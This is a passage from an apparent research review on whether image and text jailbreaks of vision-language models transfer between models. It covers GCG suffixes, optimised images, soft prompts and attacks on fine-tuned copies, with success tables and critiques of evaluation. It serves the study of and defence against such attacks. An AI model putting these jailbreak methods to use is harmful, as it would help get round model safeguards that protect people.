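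Wang and colleagues then modified the attack to make the image less sensitive to fine-tuning, and added wording to the request. This combination succeeded on 86.5 to 99.2 percent of requests across the eight safety-tuned copies, including those with an updated encoder. The added wording was a request for the same opening phrase that the rule counted as success, so these rates are hard to interpret. Without the wording, the modified image succeeded on 17.7 percent of requests to the fully fine-tuned 7B model.

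A separate test used the images without the added wording and measured toxic language in the model's continuations of short texts. One automatic classifier rated 15.1 percent of the continuations as toxic in some way with no attack, 8.2 percent with the ordinary unlimited image and 58.2 percent with the modified one. The modified image therefore affected a fully fine-tuned copy. But producing toxic language is easier than giving useful help with a harmful task, and this test does not show that the image would get the model to give such help.

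Text jailbreaks also transfer only partially to fine-tuned copies. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned eight open language models on five tasks each. They used GCG, the text attack of Zou and colleagues, to make a separate prompt for each harmful request. Prompts made on the original models succeeded on 9 to 40 percent of requests to the copies, depending on the model, compared with 30 to 70 percent for prompts made directly on the copies. Prompts made on an unrelated model did worse than those made on a copy's original.

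A modified attack raised the rates on the copies to between 63 and 89 percent. Tan and colleagues judged the answers with the HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected as unreliable.

An attacker with access to the open original can therefore attack a fine-tuned copy much more easily than an unrelated model. This advantage does not extend far beyond such copies. Wang and colleagues report that their images transferred poorly to OpenAI's GPT-4o and even to Qwen2.5-VL, the next generation of the same family.

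## Conflicting reports and how success was counted

Before Schaeffer and colleagues ran their study, several groups had tested optimised images on VLMs that weren't used to optimise them, and one had reported clear success on four open models. The groups disagree partly because they counted success differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared 18 other papers on attacking VLMs with images. They listed four with successful transfer, four with none, two with mixed results, and eight that gave no indication. Two of the four successes involved tasks other than jailbreaking, such as making a model misclassify a picture, and a third covered both misclassification and jailbreaks. The fourth, *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024), claimed transfer for jailbreaks alone.

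### Tests that found little or no transfer

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Image Hijacks*, optimised images to make a VLM output a fixed sentence, leak the user's text, state a false fact or comply with harmful requests. Each type of attack worked more than 80 percent of the time on the attacked model, a version of LLaVA with Llama 2 Chat as its language model. For jailbreaks, the researchers read the answers to 100 held-out requests themselves and counted a success only if the model made a reasonable effort at the harmful task.

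Bailey and colleagues also optimised single images against two VLMs at once. These images worked on both models, which they took as a sign that transfer to other models might become possible. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, however, Bailey's team were unable to show such transfer. This is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the ensemble had only two models and the images were not designed as jailbreaks.

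In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) optimised images to make a VLM more likely to produce text from a small collection of harmful passages. Schaeffer and colleagues report that these images also made the output of other VLMs more toxic, but that Qi and colleagues did not show that the images fully jailbroke those models.

Chen, Han and colleagues (2024) retested both methods in *Red Teaming GPT-4V*. They optimised images on MiniGPT-4, an open VLM, and tried them on five other models with 1,445 harmful questions. They also tested FigStep, which writes the harmful request into the picture as text and needs no surrogate. The table shows the percentage of answers that Llama-Guard classified as harmful.

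| Model | No attack | Qi and colleagues' method | Bailey and colleagues' method | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 (the surrogate) | 9.7 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 17.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| Fuyu | 8.7 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 34.9 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.5 |
| CogVLM | 7.0 | 9.7 | 8.4 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4V | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The optimised images more than tripled the success rate on MiniGPT-4. They changed the rate by less than 3 points on the other five models, and four of the ten changes were decreases. FigStep raised the rate by 8 to 26 points on the four open targets, so the test could detect a jailbreak that worked on them.

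Chen and colleagues suggested that the images failed on GPT-4V because the model could still recognise the harmful question in plain text. This cannot be the whole explanation, because MiniGPT-4 also received the question in plain text and the images worked there. The difference in safety training may matter more, since MiniGPT-4's language model, Vicuna, had no specific safety training.

The test is a limited measure of transfer because Chen and colleagues used a single surrogate, and their images jailbroke even that model on only about a third of the questions. Images that work better on their surrogate might also work better on other models. However, Schaeffer and colleagues' images worked much better on the models they were optimized against, and they still did not transfer.

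### The test on early-fusion models

The groups above optimised their images on VLMs with a separate vision encoder and a connector. Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, asked whether image jailbreaks also work on early-fusion models. They studied Meta's Chameleon, the only open early-fusion family at the time, which has versions with 7 and 30 billion parameters, both with safety training.

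Chameleon converts an image into 1,024 vectors, then replaces each with a token from a fixed vocabulary. This blocks the usual attack because the attacker has no gradient to follow. A slight change to a pixel usually leaves the token the same, and otherwise switches it abruptly to a different one.

Rando and colleagues got around this by training a small network to approximate the replacement step with a smooth function. They calculated gradients through this network, which they called a shortcut. One version, the embedding shortcut, skips the tokens and produces the vectors that the rest of the model takes as input. The other, the 1-hot shortcut, produces a weighted mixture of tokens.

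They used 100 harmful requests from the public JailbreakBench set and kept 80 for testing. One judge model checked whether each answer was unsafe, and another checked whether it was a refusal. They also optimised text suffixes with GCG and tried them on the same targets. The table shows the attack success rates, in percent, for images and suffixes optimised on ten requests.

| Attack | Chameleon-7B (the surrogate) | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
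|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.8 |
| Image, embedding shortcut | 72.5 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Image, 1-hot shortcut | 53.8 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GCG text suffix | 50.0 | 6.3 | 41.3 |

The images worked at least as well as the text suffix on the model they were optimised for and had almost no effect on the other two. With 80 test requests, the rise on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8 to 10.0 percent amounts to one additional request. LLaVA-1.6 refused slightly more often with the images than without. Chameleon-30B refused 79 of the 80 requests with or without an image.

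Images that Rando and colleagues optimised for one request at a time did no better, with success rates of 0 percent on Chameleon-30B and 10 percent on LLaVA-1.6. They concluded that the transfer problem Schaeffer and colleagues had found also exists in early-fusion models.

This result is more convincing because LLaVA-1.6 was open to some transferred attacks. The text suffix succeeded on 33 of the 80 requests to that model. Text transfer was erratic, though. A suffix optimised on 20 requests instead of ten succeeded on only 7.5 percent, below the baseline rate.

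The embedding-shortcut images were a poor test of transfer. In a separate experiment with one image per request, Rando and colleagues tested the images on Chameleon-7B with the shortcut turned off. The success rate fell from 70.0 to 0.0 percent for the embedding shortcut, and from 71.3 to 47.5 percent for the 1-hot shortcut. An image that fails without the shortcut on the model it was optimized on is unlikely to work on a different model. The 1-hot images are the fairer test, and they did not transfer either.

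The study is also much smaller than the one by Schaeffer and colleagues. Rando and colleagues attacked one model at a time and tried two targets. One target, Chameleon-30B, refused nearly everything, and the researchers describe the Chameleon models as "overly safe" because they often refuse harmless instructions too. The experiment shows that an image optimised on one early-fusion model failed on a larger model of the same family and on a model with a different design. It does not show whether images would transfer between more similar early-fusion models, or whether optimising them on an ensemble of surrogates would help.

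### The claim of successful transfer

Niu and colleagues optimised images against three versions of MiniGPT-4 at once, two containing Vicuna in different sizes and one containing Llama 2. They used 25 harmful requests from AdvBench for the optimisation and 100 others for testing, and did not limit how much the pixels could change. They then tried the images on four other VLMs.

They divided successful answers into three types. Type I answers respond directly to the request with harmful content. Type II answers partly address the request and partly describe harmful content in the image. Type III answers repeat or rephrase the request and contain little information. The table gives success rates in percent. "Either of two images" combines the results of two images from separate runs, and the last column counts only the type I answers in that combined result.

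| Target model | One image | Two images, averaged | Either of two images | Type I only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 55 | 42 | 59 | 59 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 41 | 30 | 59 | 25 |
| InstructBLIP | 24 | 19 | 33 | 6 |
| LLaVA | 25 | 21 | 28 | 28 |

Niu and colleagues have a reasonable case for transfer. They tested several target models on requests they had not used in the optimisation. Their rule, as they describe it, counts both refusals and irrelevant answers as failures. For mPLUG-Owl2 and LLaVA, every success was a direct harmful answer, so the looser categories of success did not inflate those two figures. Success rates on all four targets also rose when they added the Llama 2 version to the ensemble of two Vicuna versions, as one would expect if larger ensembles improve transfer.

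The headline figures of 59 percent come from the combined result, which favours the attack most because it allows two tries. The paper describes the averaged row only as the result of "averaging" the two images, and some of that row's numbers are hard to reconcile with the combined row. For MiniGPT-v2, the averaged row gives 1 percent for type II answers. If this is the mean of the two images' success rates, the images together produced at most two such answers to the 100 requests, but the combined row lists 15. The averaged row may instead show the result of blending the two images into one.

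### Five possible explanations for the disagreement

Schaeffer and colleagues used AdvBench, one of the datasets Niu and colleagues had used, and found almost no transfer. They wrote that they were not sure why the results differed, and offered five conjectures. The published evidence supports some of these well and others less well.

According to Schaeffer and colleagues, Niu and colleagues counted any answer as a successful jailbreak if it did not begin with a set refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Under that rule, an image that made a model answer every prompt with gibberish would have a 100 percent success rate.

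Niu and colleagues describe their rule differently, saying that irrelevant answers count as failures. Only the evaluation code or the original answers could settle which account is right. In either case, useless answers can be miscounted as successes, and Rando and colleagues encountered this problem even with judge models. When they added a defence called Circuit Breakers, Chameleon often produced gibberish, which the judges sometimes labelled as a successful jailbreak. The researchers therefore excluded any answer from the defended model that contained more than 15 special characters.

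Schaeffer and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if it was both harmful and useful, whereas Niu and colleagues counted all three types of answer. An answer that only repeats the request does not help a user do harm. Counting only type I answers lowers the combined result from 59 to 25 percent for MiniGPT-v2 and from 33 to 6 percent for InstructBLIP. The conjecture that broad categories inflated the results explains much of the apparent transfer to these two models, but none of it to LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl2. Schaeffer and colleagues also could not work out how Niu and colleagues had sorted answers into the three types.

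Niu and colleagues did not report how often the four target models complied without an optimised image. This is the most serious gap, because open VLMs answer some harmful requests anyway.

Niu and colleagues published an example in which LLaVA wrote a fake news article about a political candidate after receiving a jailbreak image. Schaeffer and colleagues sent LLaVA the same request without an image, and it wrote a nearly identical article about a candidate in a scandal. This example is therefore not evidence of transfer, but one request cannot show that the other successes would also have occurred without an image.

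The differences between the four targets support the same interpretation. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' overview of open VLMs, InstructBLIP uses the same vision encoder as MiniGPT-4, while LLaVA uses a different one. If the images exploited something in the encoder, they should have worked better on InstructBLIP than on LLaVA. Instead, they produced type I answers to 6 percent of requests on InstructBLIP and 28 percent on LLaVA. This would make sense if LLaVA answers more harmful requests to begin with.

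Many of the rates that Niu and colleagues compare differ by about 5 points, which is less than the variation of about 10 points that Schaeffer and colleagues saw from random sampling alone. Adding the Llama 2 version to the ensemble raised the rates on the four targets by 6, 1, 7 and 1 points. All four changes are in the expected direction, but none is larger than that variation.

Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that the roughly 25 percent success rate reported for LLaVA is close to the baseline they measured across their own models, including LLaVA 1.5. Chen and colleagues measured a baseline of 17.9 percent for LLaVA 1.5, using different questions and a different judge. Both baselines suggest that most, and perhaps all, of the reported success on LLaVA would have occurred without the image.

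Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that Niu and colleagues started the optimisation from a picture related to the request, such as a grenade for a question about bombs. A model that described the picture could then count as jailbroken. This seems to apply to a different experiment, in which Niu and colleagues used topical pictures to find small changes that could be added to any image. For the unrestricted images, they say they did not use topical pictures and could start from uniform grey. The transfer test followed that setup.

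The Type II answers that Niu and colleagues report in the transfer test, including 17 percent for InstructBLIP, still support the conjecture. These answers partly describe harmful content in the image, and it is unclear what harmful content the model could have described if the image had started as plain grey.

### Checks for a claim of transfer

A simple example shows why the baseline matters so much. Suppose a target model complies with 25 of 100 harmful requests when it receives an optimised image. If it also complies with 25 of them without the image, the attack has achieved nothing, even though its success rate is 25 percent. What matters is the gain:

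gain = success rate with the optimised image − baseline rate

The success rate alone cannot show whether a jailbreak transferred, because it has to be compared with the baseline. A 25 percent success rate would be a gain of 20 points, and good evidence of transfer, if the baseline were 5 percent, but it would be little evidence if the baseline were already close to 25 percent.

Suppose instead that the baseline is 15 percent, so that the gain is 10 points. Whether this is a real effect depends on the number of requests. If each answer is treated as an independent draw, the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₀, each measured on n requests, is

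√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₀(1 − p₀)/n )

With 100 requests and a true success rate of 25 percent, the standard error of the difference between two measurements is about 6 points. Two measurements of the same unchanged model would then differ by more than 12 points about one time in twenty, so a gain of 10 points could easily be chance. With Chen and colleagues' 1,445 questions, the 12-point margin falls to about 3 points. Using the same requests in both measurements usually reduces the noise somewhat, but these figures give a useful idea of its size. The variation of about 10 points that Schaeffer and colleagues observed is roughly what one would expect from a test set of about 100 requests.

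Anyone claiming that an image jailbreak transfers should measure the baseline on the same target with the same requests and judge. An ordinary image is a useful second baseline, because adding any image may change how a VLM responds. They should also sample several answers to each request, or use enough requests that the gain is clearly larger than the noise.

The judge needs to look for harmful and useful content, since the absence of a refusal is weak evidence of a jailbreak. No automatic judge is fully reliable, and Schaeffer and colleagues rejected two that other groups have used. If a judge makes the same mistakes with and without the image, they will distort the measured gain from adding the image less than the success rate. This no longer holds if the image changes the kind of answer the model gives, for example by making it produce gibberish that the judge mistakes for harmful content.

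Schaeffer and colleagues found strong transfer among near-identical models, so success on a model very similar to the surrogate is weak evidence of transfer to commercial systems. Targets should include models whose vision encoder, language model and developer are different from the surrogate's. It also helps to include an attack known to work on the targets, as Chen and colleagues did with FigStep and Rando and colleagues with text suffixes. Without one, a negative result could mean that the target resists all attacks.

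| Study | Baseline reported | Judging of answers | Requests tested | Models outside the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | No | Three types of relevant answer | 100 | 4 open models |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | Llama-Guard | 1,445 | 4 open models and GPT-4V |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Yes | Claude 3 Opus, rating harm and usefulness | 104 (AdvBench) | Up to 29 open models |
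| Rando and colleagues | Yes | Two judge models, for harm and refusal | 80 | 2 open models |

The three studies that reported a baseline found little or no transfer, but they also have weaknesses. Rando and colleagues used 80 requests, so they could have missed a gain of several points on LLaVA-1.6. None of the three tested mPLUG-Owl2, which gave Niu and colleagues their best result. With a single image, that model produced direct harmful answers to 55 percent of requests, far more than sampling noise could produce from a low baseline. This would be an exception to the 2024 findings if mPLUG-Owl2 complies with 10 percent of these requests without the image, but if it complies with about half, there was no transfer.

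## The view that images act on representations private to each model

Better scoring settles much of the disagreement over whether images transferred, but it does not explain why they failed where text suffixes sometimes succeeded. In October 2025, Gupta and colleagues argued that an attack can transfer if it changes something all models take in, such as text, but usually cannot if it changes the internal vectors of one particular model. They call the first kind a data-space attack and the second a representation-space attack. In their view, an image jailbreak behaves like a representation-space attack because the language model receives the picture only as vectors made by that VLM's own connector.

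Two of the five authors, Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi Koyejo, also worked on the 2024 study whose result the hypothesis is meant to explain. Schaeffer proposed the hypothesis.

### The case for the view

Developers train different language models on much the same text and for much the same purpose. The models therefore learn to respond to text in similar ways, even if their internal vectors are very different. A suffix that exploits one model's response to text has a fair chance of exploiting another's.

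Nothing comparable pushes two connectors to become similar. They can work equally well and still turn the same photograph into quite different vectors. Gupta and colleagues compare the effect of an image on the language model to that of a brain implant, which alters brain activity directly, without passing through the senses.

This view would explain several results. Sharing a vision encoder did not help images transfer, because the connector changes the encoder's output before the language model receives it. Sharing a language model did not help either, because different connectors pass it different vectors. Images did transfer between VLMs whose connectors started from the same weights and had similar training, but not to the two-stage model, whose connector was first trained separately.

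### Two networks that compute the same function

Gupta and colleagues support the view with a theorem about a very simple pair of networks. Network A turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), which is its representation of the input. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

Network B computes the same outputs with different internal numbers. Its representation is A's representation multiplied by the inverse of some matrix Q, and its weights make up for the change:

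φ_B(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x)

w_B = Qᵀw

The matrices cancel, so B gives the same output as A for every input:

f_B(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

Suppose an attacker finds a small change δ to the input x that harms A. Because the two networks agree on every input, including x + δ, the attack does exactly the same harm to B, whatever Q is.

Now suppose the attacker adds δ to A's representation instead. A's output changes by w · δ. If the attacker adds the same δ to B's representation, B's output becomes

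(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w · φ(x) + w · (Qδ)

The change is now w · (Qδ), so the attack does equal harm to both networks only if

w · (Qδ) = w · δ

For example, suppose the representation has two numbers, with w = (1, 0) and δ = (3, 0). The harm to A is 3. If Q is a quarter turn, Qδ is (0, 3) and the harm to B is zero. If Q is a half turn, the harm to B is −3, so the attack pushes B in the opposite direction. Gupta and colleagues also write the condition as wᵀQ = wᵀ, which is stricter than a single attack needs because it makes every possible δ do equal harm to both networks.

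They then work out how much harm would carry over if Q were a random rotation or reflection. For a δ of fixed length, the attacker does most harm to A by pointing it in the direction of w. The share of this harm that reaches B is

R = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. In two dimensions, two random directions often point roughly the same way. In thousands of dimensions they are almost always close to a right angle, where the cosine is zero. The average size of R, ignoring its sign, is about √(2/(πH)), and the probability that its size is at least t is no more than 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

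Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters use vectors of H = 4,096 numbers. At that size, the average share of the harm that carries over is √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 1.2 percent. The chance that 10 percent or more carries over is at most 2·exp(−4,095 × 0.01/2), or about 3 in a billion. Half of the time, the harm that carries over has the wrong sign.

### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues ran experiments on image classifiers, language models and VLMs. They present most of the results as charts, so they give few exact numbers.

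| Attacked models | What the researchers optimised | Models they tried it on | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One to seven image classifiers | A change to the pixels | Other classifiers of the same design | Similar to the attacked models, or slightly lower |
| One to seven image classifiers | A change to the vectors at one layer | Other classifiers of the same design | Little or none |
| One language model | 80 vectors placed before the request | Unrelated language models | Almost none |
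| One version of a small Llama 3 model | 80 vectors placed before the request | Other fine-tuned versions of it | Consistent, and often as strong as on the attacked model |
| Two Prismatic VLMs | A text suffix | 14 other Prismatic VLMs | 0 to 100 percent of requests |
| One VLM | An image's vectors just after the connector | Other VLMs | Successful |

The cleanest experiment used image classifiers. The researchers trained ten copies of the ResNet18 network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. The copies differed only in their random seed, and all reached about 95 percent accuracy. The researchers then took 20 pictures from one category and looked for a single change that would make a network assign all of them to another chosen category. Changes to the pixels also worked on copies they had not attacked. Changes to the internal vectors worked on the attacked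 copies but rarely transferred to others, except occasionally at layer 1, where the copies may not yet have diverged much. Attacking more copies at once did not improve transfer.

The copies shared their design and training data, so a different random seed alone was enough to make their internal vectors incompatible. The success of the pixel changes is less impressive because of how much the researchers let each value change, with limits ranging from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, as is usual, the widest limit let the attacker replace the pictures completely.

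For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are vectors that an attacker optimises and places in front of the vectors of the user's text. These vectors need not correspond to any words. A soft prompt only fits models that use vectors of the same length, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups by vector length and tested transfer within each group. They attacked each model five times, had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rate from 1 to 5 how harmful and helpful the answers were, and compared these ratings with those for answers given without an attack. Soft prompts that worked on the attacked model mostly had no effect on the others.

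The attacks' results varied widely between runs, even on the models they were designed for. Gupta and colleagues say that this limits their conclusions about language models. They did not run a text attack on the same eight models, but relied on the results of Zou and colleagues, who used other models and a looser standard for judging success. Meade and colleagues had found that the suffixes used in such text attacks often fail on models with thorough safety training, so a direct comparison might have shown a smaller difference between image and text attacks.

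The fine-tuning experiment tested the condition in the theorem. It used the 13 versions of a small Llama 3 model described earlier, whose vectors had a high average cosine similarity. Soft prompts transferred between versions from the same training run and between versions trained on different datasets.

The researchers also measured centered kernel alignment (CKA). Unlike cosine similarity, which compares the vectors two models give for the same input, CKA compares which inputs each model represents as similar, so rotating all the vectors does not change it. CKA was above 0.99 for every pair of fine-tuned versions, but ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 for unrelated models. Some unrelated models therefore arranged their inputs almost identically but in different coordinates, and soft prompts still did not transfer between them, as the theorem predicts for networks that differ by a rotation.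 The high values call for some caution because the researchers compared only 100 inputs, and the formula they print omits the usual step of subtracting the average vector. Without that step, anything common to all the inputs raises the score.

The researchers generated the text suffixes by running the GCG attack on eight pairs of VLMs from the Prismatic suite. They gave the models no image, so the experiment tested only the language side. Transfer tended to be stronger between VLMs with the same language model, and the vision encoder seemed to make little difference. Some of these suffixes transferred within the suite, whereas the images in the 2024 study had not, even when optimised on eight models at once.

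That contrast is the best evidence that the route into the model matters, but an image also gives the attacker far more values to adjust than a short suffix does. So does a soft prompt, since 80 vectors of 4,096 numbers make 327,680 adjustable values. An attack with so many values might fail to transfer because it fits its surrogate model too closely, even if the models' representations were not private.

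In the last experiment, Gupta and colleagues skipped the vision encoder and the connector. They took the connector's output vectors for an image and optimised them directly against the language model. The resulting vectors also jailbroke other VLMs. They concluded that the connector prevents ordinary image jailbreaks from transferring, and that the language models behind it are similar enough to share the weakness.

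This makes sense for VLMs built on the same language model, because their language models are in effect fine-tuned copies of one original, like the Llama versions. Transfer between VLMs with unrelated language models would be harder to reconcile with the failure of the soft prompts to transfer, since those also went straight into the language model. The attack is impractical in either case, because a user can send a VLM only pixels, and finding an image that produces the right vectors would require knowing the target's connector.

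### Pixels are shared input too

The theorem describes an attacker who adds the same vector inside both networks. An attacker with an image jailbreak gives both VLMs the same pixels, and each model computes its own vectors from them. Under the theorem's definitions, this is an attack on shared input, the kind that transfers perfectly.

A difference in coordinates between two VLMs cannot stop an image from transferring if the language model compensates for it. Suppose VLM B is a copy of VLM A, except that the connector's output is multiplied by Q⁻¹ and the language model undoes this with Q. If Q is a random rotation, the two connectors would give nearly perpendicular vectors for the same picture. But A and B would answer every request about every picture identically, so any image that jailbroke A would also jailbreak B.

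A retitled version of the paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, emphasizes the connector more. According to its abstract, text enters every model through a shared tokenizer, while each VLM's own connector maps images to vectors, so the same change to an image produces perpendicular vectors in different models and cannot transfer. But perpendicular vectors alone do not explain the failure, since VLMs A and B have them too. The abstract also mentions experiments on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs than CIFAR-10.

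The classifier results raise the same difficulty. Each classifier passes the pixels through its own layers, and the ten ResNet18 copies had incompatible internal vectors, yet pixel changes still transferred between them. In *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Inkawhich (2019) chose the pixel changes for their effect on one classifier's internal layers. The method beat competition-winning attacks by more than 30 percent on measures of whether another classifier gave a particular wrong label. Inkawhich took this as a sign that well-trained classifiers have similar abstract representations. An attack can therefore aim at one model's private vectors and still transfer, as long as the attacker delivers it through the pixels.

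A modified version of the view survives these objections. Training makes two VLMs give similar answers about ordinary photographs, but a jailbreak image looks like nothing in the training data, so nothing has made the two models respond to it in the same way. Text gives an attacker less room, because each token in a suffix has a vector that usually appeared many times in the language model's training, even if the combination is new. Pixels may be able to push the connector's output towards vectors that no training example produced. On this account, jailbreak images fail to transfer because the models compute different functions on unusual images, and the private coordinates matter only as a sign that the connectors were trained separately.

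Gupta and colleagues come close to saying this themselves. They write that VLMs extract features from images in a brittle way and handle text more robustly. They also suggest that successful language models all develop much the same internals, whereas the internals of vision encoders joined to a language model by a connector depend on how each was trained. Their theorem does not show this, because it assumes two networks that compute the same function.

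Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that other groups have made images that transfer between VLMs, but they list three differences from their own setting. Some of those images carry a meaning a person could recognise, some only make a model's language more toxic, and some target one request or answer instead of working on many. Gupta and colleagues don't know which difference matters most. They suggest that universal jailbreak images may be especially brittle and therefore "more representation-space like". This makes the distinction a matter of degree, which makes it harder to predict which images should transfer.

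The two readings imply different defences. The 2025 paper suggests that randomly permuting a model's weights might protect it, and the abstract of the later version describes the mismatch between the parts of modular systems as a natural defence. If a developer permutes the weights without changing the model's outputs, soft prompts made for the original will stop working, but jailbreak images will work as before because the model still responds to the same pixels in the same way. To resist images, the developer would have to change how the model responds to them, for example by retraining the connector from a different random start.

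### How much the connector explains

The two-stage model's resistance and the success of attacks that skipped the connector both point to the connector in particular.

To find where VLMs diverge, Gupta and colleagues also gave pairs of them 100 photographs from CIFAR-10 and compared their vectors after the vision encoder, after the connector and in the last layer of the language model. No two VLMs had similar vectors after the connector, but those with the same language model had very similar vectors in the last layer. However, the chart of CKA scores, which ignore rotation, shows high values after the connector for some groups of models. The connectors in those groups may differ mainly in the coordinates they use, and a language model trained together with its connector can adapt to its coordinates.

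Other results are hard to attribute to the connector alone. In Wang and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning the vision encoder reduced transfer far more than fine-tuning the connector did. In the 2024 study, transfer also faded as a single model kept training on the same data. A large enough change to any part of a VLM seems able to break an image jailbreak. The connector may matter most among independently built VLMs because developers usually train it from scratch but often reuse the same ready-made encoder.

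Early-fusion models are a more serious problem for this view because they have no connector. The images that Rando and colleagues optimised on the smaller Chameleon model failed on the larger one. If the two sizes share a vocabulary of image tokens and convert images to tokens in the same way, a picture reaches both as the same tokens, as text does, and the view would predict some transfer.

Gupta and colleagues did not test early-fusion models. They suggest that the Chameleon models must also have dissimilar internal vectors for images, but they infer this from the failure to transfer, so this supposed dissimilarity cannot support their explanation. The Chameleon result is also a weak test because the larger model refused almost everything. A better test would use two early-fusion models that turn images into tokens in the same way and are vulnerable to at least one transferred text attack.

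The theorem's simplicity also limits it, as Gupta and colleagues point out. Real networks differ by more than a rotation, since they start from different weights and see their training data in a different order. Their functions differ too, so even attacks on shared input transfer unevenly, with rates from 0 to 100 percent for text suffixes. Models with a common origin differ by much less than a random rotation, which is why soft prompts transferred between the Llama versions. The theorem establishes that private coordinates can block an attack that inserts vectors directly, but it gives no estimate of how often two real VLMs will respond in the same way to the same optimised image.

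### The prediction that larger models will be easier to attack

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on one shared representation of the world as they grow and learn from more data, even if some learn from text and others from images. If both this hypothesis and the private-representation view are right, large models' representations should become more alike, and attacks on them should transfer more easily. Gupta and colleagues cautiously draw this conclusion and suggest that a single representation-space attack might eventually work on many models.

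How much convergence the forecast needs depends on the attack. A soft prompt transfers only if the models use the same coordinates, and agreement up to a rotation is not enough. It is not obvious why larger models that start from different random weights would end up with the same coordinates. An image sent as pixels does not need shared coordinates, but the models must still respond similarly to a very unusual picture. Studies from 2026 have tested the hypothesis itself, mostly with ordinary inputs, and their results are mixed.

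Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, re-examined the original evidence. Huh and colleagues had taken 1,024 pictures with captions. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many items the two lists shared. With one pair of models, Koepke and colleagues found an overlap of 13.5 percent on the 1,024 items, but only 0.8 percent when they drew the neighbours from 15 million. In a small collection, two models can pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. The models still agreed on broad categories but disagreed on finer detail, such as whether two pictures of cars are alike because they show the same car model or because they were taken from the same angle.

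Huh and colleagues had also reported that stronger language models agreed better with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that this trend levels off for recent models. This counts against the general hypothesis but has less bearing on image jailbreaks, because transfer requires two VLMs to process the same picture alike, not a vision model to agree with a language model. Agreement between models of the same kind stayed stable as the collection grew.

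The link between vision and language may matter more for the connector. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* that no linear map can align existing vision and language representations. They attribute the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist however large models become. If they are right, connectors will always translate imperfectly, and separately trained connectors may continue to do so in different ways. That last point is an inference, since Gideoni and colleagues were studying why VLMs fail at simple tasks, not attack transfer.

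Some of the similarity between models may not come from what they have learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which studied language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, found an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864 for randomly initialised models, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Much of the measured similarity must therefore come from a common architecture. The similarity that remained after training was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the layers that determine the answer. A jailbreak has to change the answer, so similarity in the earlier layers might not be enough for it to transfer.

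*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides the most favourable evidence for convergence. Murphy and Brostow compared how internal vectors affect a model's output, which is closer to what an attack exploits than how the vectors are arranged. For each word, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the model's vectors most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then tested whether these directions match across 45 open models, including language models, image classifiers and VLMs.

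The directions approximately matched after a rotation. Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation on some of the words and used it to carry the directions for other words from one language model to another. The carried directions had effects similar to those of the new model's own directions, and the agreement between the two was 92 percent of what the best linear map achieved. They also carried directions from language models into a small VLM, Qwen3-VL-2B, and added them to its vectors for one half of a picture. In 92 percent of tests, the VLM then reported the new object in that half. Directions carried between language models and classifiers that had never seen text had only 20 to 23 percent of the effect of the receiving model's own directions.

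This suggests that different models have similar weak points in different coordinates, but it does not give an attacker a way to exploit them. Murphy and Brostow needed access to the internals of both models to fit the rotation, and an attacker does not have that access to a closed model. Their steering also acts on vectors inside the model, which an attacker who can send only images cannot edit directly. The finding is still indirectly encouraging for such an attacker, because models whose internal directions have similar effects might also respond similarly to the same image, if it moves their vectors in corresponding directions.

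Their results give little reason to expect further gains from scale. Agreement between language models from different families rose with size up to about 1 billion parameters and then levelled off. The VLMs in the 2024 study had language models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, so by this measure they were already past that point, and images still did not transfer between them.

The closest test of the forecast used text jailbreaks. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) covers 20 open models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers measured how similarly each pair of models represented 10,000 ordinary prompts and how well a fixed set of jailbreaks transferred between them. Transfer was never poor between models with highly similar representations, although strong jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar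 pairs. The relationship appeared tighter among larger models.

That fits the forecast, but it doesn't fit a sharp line between data-space and representation-space attacks. Text is shared input, so if the line were strict, the similarity of the models' internal vectors should not affect whether a text jailbreak transfers. A simpler explanation for the correlation could be that models that have learned similar functions tend to have both similar representations and similar weaknesses. The same would then hold for images, and the forecast would depend on whether larger VLMs come to respond similarly to images unlike any in their training data. Researchers could test this by repeating the 2024 attack on one family of VLMs in several sizes, with a separately trained connector for each model.

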